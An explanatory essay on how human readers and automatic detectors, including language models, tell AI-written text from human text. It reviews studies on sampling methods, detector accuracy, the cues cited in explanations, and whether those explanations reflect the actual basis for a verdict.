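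An AI label probably affects some texts more than others. Readers supply many of the links that make a text coherent, and they may stop trying if they believe that no author meant anything by it. "I'm in the bath" is a sensible answer to a doorbell if the reader assumes that a person is being helpful, but a reader who expects nonsense from a program might mark it as irrelevant. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study looked for meaning in GPT-2's stories, but they didn't know that a machine had written them. If readers do stop trying, an AI label would lower the score of a text that leaves much unsaid more than the score of one that spells everything out, which would change the ranking of the texts as well as their average score.

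*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) examined how readers disagreed over one human essay and one AI essay. About 54% thought the human essay was better, and 25% preferred the AI one. Those who preferred the human essay said that the AI essay lacked coherent logic. According to the researchers, these readers had overlooked the AI essay's logical structure and mistaken off-topic passages in the human essay for coherent ones, while readers who preferred the AI essay had mistaken its invented evidence for real data. With only two essays, the study can't separate the effect of readers' beliefs about the author from the effects of other differences between the essays.

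Even without a label, readers may guess whether a machine wrote a text, and their guess may affect how they judge it. Chen and colleagues warn that when a study asks people both to rate a work and to judge its source, the two answers will be linked, whichever comes first. Researchers can partly avoid this by asking one group to rate coherence, without mentioning AI, and another to guess the author. To measure how belief itself affects the scores, they would have to assign labels at random and include texts whose coherence depends on what readers are willing to fill in.

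## Do automatic detectors use the same cues as readers?

Detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text, use some of the same cues as readers, but they also pick up statistical patterns that readers don't notice. One change in how GPT-2 picked words made its text harder for people to recognise as machine-written but easier for a detector. Some of the best detectors of 2026 are ordinary language models, which can explain their verdicts. Their explanations often resemble those of human readers, but a cue in an explanation may not have influenced the verdict.

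### Odd words and missing words

A language model gives a tiny probability to each of thousands of words that hardly fit. These probabilities can add up to a substantial share of the total, so a program that draws from all the words will sometimes pick a strange one. A common remedy is to limit each choice to the 40 most likely words.

Suppose that words outside the top 40 have a combined probability of 10% at every step, and that one in five of those the program picks makes no sense in its place. Suppose also that a person writing about the same subject uses just as many unlikely words, all of them sensible. Three passages of 150 words might then look like this:

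| Passage | Unlikely words | Unlikely words that make no sense |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | 15 | 0 |
| By a model that picks from all words | 15 | 3 |
| By a model that picks from the 40 likeliest | 0 | 0 |

A reader who looks for words that make no sense will catch the second passage but not the third, and few readers would notice that a passage contains no surprising words. A program that counts unlikely words can detect this, so it will catch the third passage, but it will miss the second.

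*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in real text. The researchers generated 192-token passages with GPT-2 and trained BERT to distinguish them from human-written web text, using a separate classifier for each method of choosing words. A simpler program used only word counts. The human readers were university students who had first worked through ten examples as a group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

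| GPT-2 picked from | BERT | Word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest words | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| The likeliest words, up to a combined probability of 96% | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| All words | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The students did worst, and both programs did best, when GPT-2 could choose from only 40 words at each step. The difference between the students' scores of 77% and 71% may be due to chance, because the test included only 50 passages of each kind.

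Word frequency explains part of BERT's success. The 500 most common words made up about 80% of the first words in GPT-2's 40-word texts. In human texts, it took at least 1,100 words to reach the same share. But BERT must have used other patterns too, since it was still right 79% of the time when GPT-2 could pick any word and word counts were of little use.

BERT classifiers did not always work on texts generated in a different way. One trained on texts in which GPT-2 picked each word from the 40 most likely was right 90% of the time on new texts of the same kind, but only 44% of the time on texts in which GPT-2 could pick any word. It had learned to recognise one way of picking words more than machine writing in general.

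The students and the classifiers sometimes missed different passages. The students recognised one as machine-generated that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital", but the classifier labelled it as human writing. A fluent passage about the growth of art education was flagged by the classifier, though the students thought a person had written it.

### Can a detector rely on coherence?

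Errors like the one about Atlanta suggest that a detector could look for incoherence directly. Marchenko and Isoieva, in *Automated bot Detection Based on Coherence Metric*, built a classifier partly on this idea, because generated texts, especially long ones, often contained logical breaks and changes of topic. But their classifier also used features of sentence structure, so we can't tell from it how well coherence would work alone.

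There is little other evidence that coherence features are enough to identify AI text. Jakesch and colleagues' rule, which relied on nonsense and repetition, was right only 58.8% of the time and would probably do worse on the more coherent text of recent models.

### Language models as detectors

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access and no examples for comparison. The full test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The researchers compared the models with trained detectors such as Pangram 4.1, a commercial program.

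Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind, so both companies have an interest in the results. The researchers have published their prompt, so others can repeat the test of the language models.

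Asking a language model who wrote the prose did not always work well. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The very low false positive rates apply to a selected set of texts. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents, including all those not in English, because they suspected that some contained machine translation or other AI text. Nearly all of Gemini's false positives in the full collection were among these documents.

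Detection may also be harder with newly published text. The researchers tested 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human. Gemini flagged only 78% of the articles Pangram labelled AI, and 0.5% of those Pangram labelled human. The two programs agreed on 95.5% of the articles, but most of these were articles both labelled human. We don't know who wrote the articles, so we can't tell which program was right when they disagreed.

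### Ideas and prose

The models judged ideas and prose separately. Ideas here are what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation, and prose is the wording. A person may give notes to a model to write up, or retell a model's story in their own words. These are Gemini 4 Carbon's results for each combination:

| Ideas | Prose | Documents | Correct about ideas | Correct about prose |
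|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 11,689 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 94.5% | 97.3% |
| Human | AI | 8,539 | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| AI | Human | 50 | 62.0% | 100% |

The 81.3% partly reflects the researchers' decision to count any human text that a model had edited as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one collection typically changed only 2% of the words. They didn't score Pangram on these documents because it uses a different definition. The 62% is based on only 50 short stories. In the smaller sample, which included the same 50 stories, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of those 50.

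Many complaints about aimless or formulaic writing concern its ideas, such as the plot, rather than its wording. If an editor replaces every cliché in a model's story but keeps the tidy plot, a detector that judges only the wording might miss that the plot came from a model.

### Which cues do the models cite?

Before giving a verdict, each model had to list the features it had noticed, quote the text and say whether each feature suggested a person or an AI. Desai and colleagues turned the explanations that two models gave for 2,432 documents into catalogues of 132 features of ideas and 119 features of prose. Several resemble things that human readers and editors had noticed:

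| Feature | The models associate it with | Similar observation by people |
|---|---|---|
| The text explains its own theme or moral | AI ideas | Expert readers noticed too much explanation and tidy summaries |
| Criticism or advice that would fit many other cases | AI ideas | Copy-editors complained of many words with little information |
| Precise facts and technical details | Human ideas | Professional writers replaced vague hints with facts |
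| Hedging and diplomatic phrasing | AI prose | One student described AI as unwilling to express opinions |

The catalogues record which features the models cited, but not how often each one led to a right answer. StoryScope provides separate evidence for the first feature, as it found that narrators explain the theme more often in AI stories than in human ones. The published examples from the catalogues were chosen because they matched earlier studies, so they can't show how much of the catalogues matches what people notice.

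In one explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the ideas in a human-written poem about a butterfly that wants to be a caterpillar again. It cited the unusual premise and the quick, unexplained ending. A line it quoted contains the misspellings "catterpillar" and "anomonoyous", which many readers would probably have mentioned first.

Models can also use details that few readers would check. When Desai and colleagues used models to identify the company behind an AI text, the output cited the way Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and the way GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list. It also cited the way Gemini gives invented people the same common names, a kind of cue that most of the expert readers had missed.

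A model may even recognise the author. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the writers' identities had been made public. Recognising a writer's style gives a model a good reason to call the text human, but the study doesn't show whether this affects its verdicts.

### The same cue on both sides

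Language models, like human readers, can treat the same feature as a sign of either human or machine writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2023 to 2026 on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts written by the same models. Most texts were 150 to 300 words long. The oldest models were right about 52% of the time, mainly because they called nearly everything human, as many untrained readers do. The middle group was right 61% of the time but wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts as machine-written. The 2026 models were right 94% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.6%.

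One of the texts, by GPT-3.5, explains medical malpractice. DeepSeek-V3 labelled it human-written, citing its coherence and specific examples. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly labelled it AI-generated, describing it as generic, with predictable transitions and an even tone. The two models cited the text's orderliness as evidence for opposite conclusions.

Yuan and colleagues then took the explanations for 120 AI texts and searched them for words associated with each cue. In this table, the first figure is the share of the model's correct "AI" answers whose explanations mention the cue, and the second is the same share for its wrong "human" answers.

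| Cue | Mixtral | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and formatting | 93%, 61% | 91%, 33% | 90%, 28% | 94%, 41% |
| Generic or abstract language | 73%, 47% | 20%, 11% | 57%, 40% | 87%, 63% |
| Coherence and transitions | 83%, 86% | 77%, 67% | 79%, 80% | 63%, 67% |
| Specific details and evidence | 40%, 66% | 34%, 48% | 33%, 42% | 62%, 78% |

Structure came up much more often when the models answered "AI", and specific details came up more often when they answered "human". Coherence came up about equally often with both. Specific details led the models to wrong answers here, much as words about family misled readers of online profiles.

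These figures don't measure cue validity, because all 120 texts were by AI and the table can't show how often human texts have the same features. The search also counted words without checking what the model meant by them. GPT-5.5 mentioned specific details in 92% of its explanations, yet it correctly labelled all of these texts as AI, so in many cases it was probably pointing out that details were missing.

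### A detector that marks its evidence

Most trained detectors give only a score, which is little help to a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents a detector called TELL that marks passages and explains why each one suggests a person or an AI. In one example, a text about file sharing says that a system uses two servers, then calls one of them the client. TELL marks the contradiction, and the user can check it.

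TELL seems less accurate than the best systems in the study by Desai and colleagues, although they were tested on different texts. Given one AI text and one human text, TELL would rate the AI text as more likely to be AI about 93% of the time. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it catches 64% of AI texts.

Five language models compared TELL's explanations with comments by the expert readers from Russell and colleagues' study, and preferred TELL's 72% of the time. Creo and Ranganath had no budget for human judges, so we don't know whether people would agree. TELL was also trained partly on the same experts' comments on other articles, so any similarity between the cues in its explanations and theirs isn't independent evidence that the cues work.

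The researchers examined some of TELL's errors and often couldn't find any specific sign of a human or AI author. A detector that must always give a reason may offer a weak one in such cases. The researchers also warn that an explanation can make users trust a wrong verdict.

### Does the cited cue explain the verdict?

A reader who suspects that AI wrote an article may then look for a reason and pick the word "crucial" because it is easy to point to. Researchers could test whether the word affected the reader's judgement by showing other readers the same article with "important" in its place. If 80 of 100 readers said AI wrote the original and 78 of another 100 said the same of the edited version, the word probably had little effect, even if most of the first group cited it.

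A model can also generate its justification after its verdict, as when Yuan and colleagues asked for the answer first and the explanation second. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the explanation could not have influenced the answer. It may still have been accurate if the model had used the same evidence to reach its answer.

TELL's explanations have a similar weakness. Its developers criticise methods that explain a score only after another program has produced it, but each of TELL's marks gives the label "human" or "AI" before the reason. During training, TELL was rewarded for reasons that another language model rated as credible, but a reason can be credible without being the one that produced the label.

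If a model is asked for its evidence before its verdict, the evidence can influence the verdict. Desai and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents. With a prompt that defined ideas and prose, the model was right about ideas 92.0% of the time. Asking it to reason through the evidence in a fixed format raised this to 96.6%, but its accuracy on prose hardly changed, from 88.8% to 88.5%. Writing out its reasons therefore seems to have helped the model judge ideas but not prose.

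Two models can also reach the same verdict for different stated reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed about who wrote the prose in 97% of 2,854 documents, but the points they called decisive had an overlap score of only 0.63, where 1 means they named the same points. Two explanations that each name two points and share one would score 0.5. Opus 5.5 matched the points itself, though two people checked a small sample and mostly agreed with it.

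The clearest test of a cited cue involved dates. In 9.5% of its explanations for entirely human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned a year, then asked the model to judge them again. Four of its verdicts on prose changed, the same number as when it judged the unaltered documents twice. The years therefore had little or no effect, although the texts may have contained other signs of their age, such as the events they described. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker detector, did depend on the years. The same edit changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, 29 of them from human to AI, while judging the unaltered documents again changed 11.
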